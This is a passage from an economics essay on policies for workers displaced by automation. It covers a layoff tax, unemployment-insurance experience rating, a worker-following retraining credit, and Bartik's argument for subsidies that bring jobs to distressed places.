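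Olivier Blanchard and Jean Tirole proposed a layoff tax of this kind in the 2000s, in work prompted by French dismissal law. A firm would pay roughly what its laid-off workers cost the unemployment fund, and judges would have less power to decide whether a dismissal was justified. The firm would then lay someone off only if the saving was larger than the cost to the public. Unlike a tax on AI layoffs, this tax would apply whatever the reason for the layoff, so a firm would gain nothing by misstating the reason.

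The proposal's weakness is that it taxes firms for layoffs when they are short of money, which could push some into bankruptcy. Blanchard and Tirole accepted that the tax should be lower where this is likely.

American unemployment insurance already works partly like this. States charge employers a higher payroll tax rate after layoffs, but only up to a maximum, so a firm already at the maximum pays nothing extra for its next layoff. Raising the maximum would bring the system closer to Blanchard and Tirole's design without creating a new tax or requiring anyone to define automation.

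Rajan's proposal for retraining also follows the worker. A firm that trained an employee would get a tax credit in three yearly parts, each payable only if that person was still employed, at that firm or another. A $3,000 credit, for example, would pay the firm $1,000 a year. The credit would encourage firms to teach skills that other employers want, while giving them almost no reason to keep a worker whom a machine could replace.

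### The case for supporting places

Wage insurance pays nothing to people who can't find another job, and in some places many people can't. Bartik counted 573 local labor markets, home to 47 million Americans, where the share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job was at least five percentage points below the national average in 2014–2018. The share in these areas averaged 68%, against 78% nationally. Of the 353 areas that were this far behind in 2000, 326 still were in 2014–2018. Helping people move away doesn't solve the problem, because those who leave take their spending with them and the area loses more jobs.

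Bartik therefore argues for keeping subsidies that bring jobs to distressed places. When an average area gains ten jobs, about two go to residents who would otherwise not be working, and the rest go to people who move in. In distressed areas, closer to three go to such residents. In his example of a job that pays $60,000 a year, the two-in-ten share means that each new job raises residents' earnings by $12,000 a year on average, which is worth about $400,000 today if the effect lasts indefinitely. At three in ten, it is worth $600,000. Both figures are well above the $196,000 that a typical incentive costs per job.

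The assumption that the effect lasts has some support. In 1936 Mississippi began offering northern manufacturers cheap factories, and most of the manufacturers that came made textiles and employed women. According to a study by Matthew Freedman that Bartik describes, over the next 20 years the share of women in the labor force was up to four percentage points higher in the counties that got the factories than in similar counties. Some of the gain lasted until at least 1980, although most of the plants had closed by about 1960. People who have held a job are easier to employ later, and their children may benefit too, so a plant that later automates could still leave a place better off.

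If a machine took over the work after ten years and the gain in earnings ended then, a job in a distressed area would have been worth about $154,000. That is less than the $196,000 cost of a typical incentive but still several times the $34,000 cost of business services.
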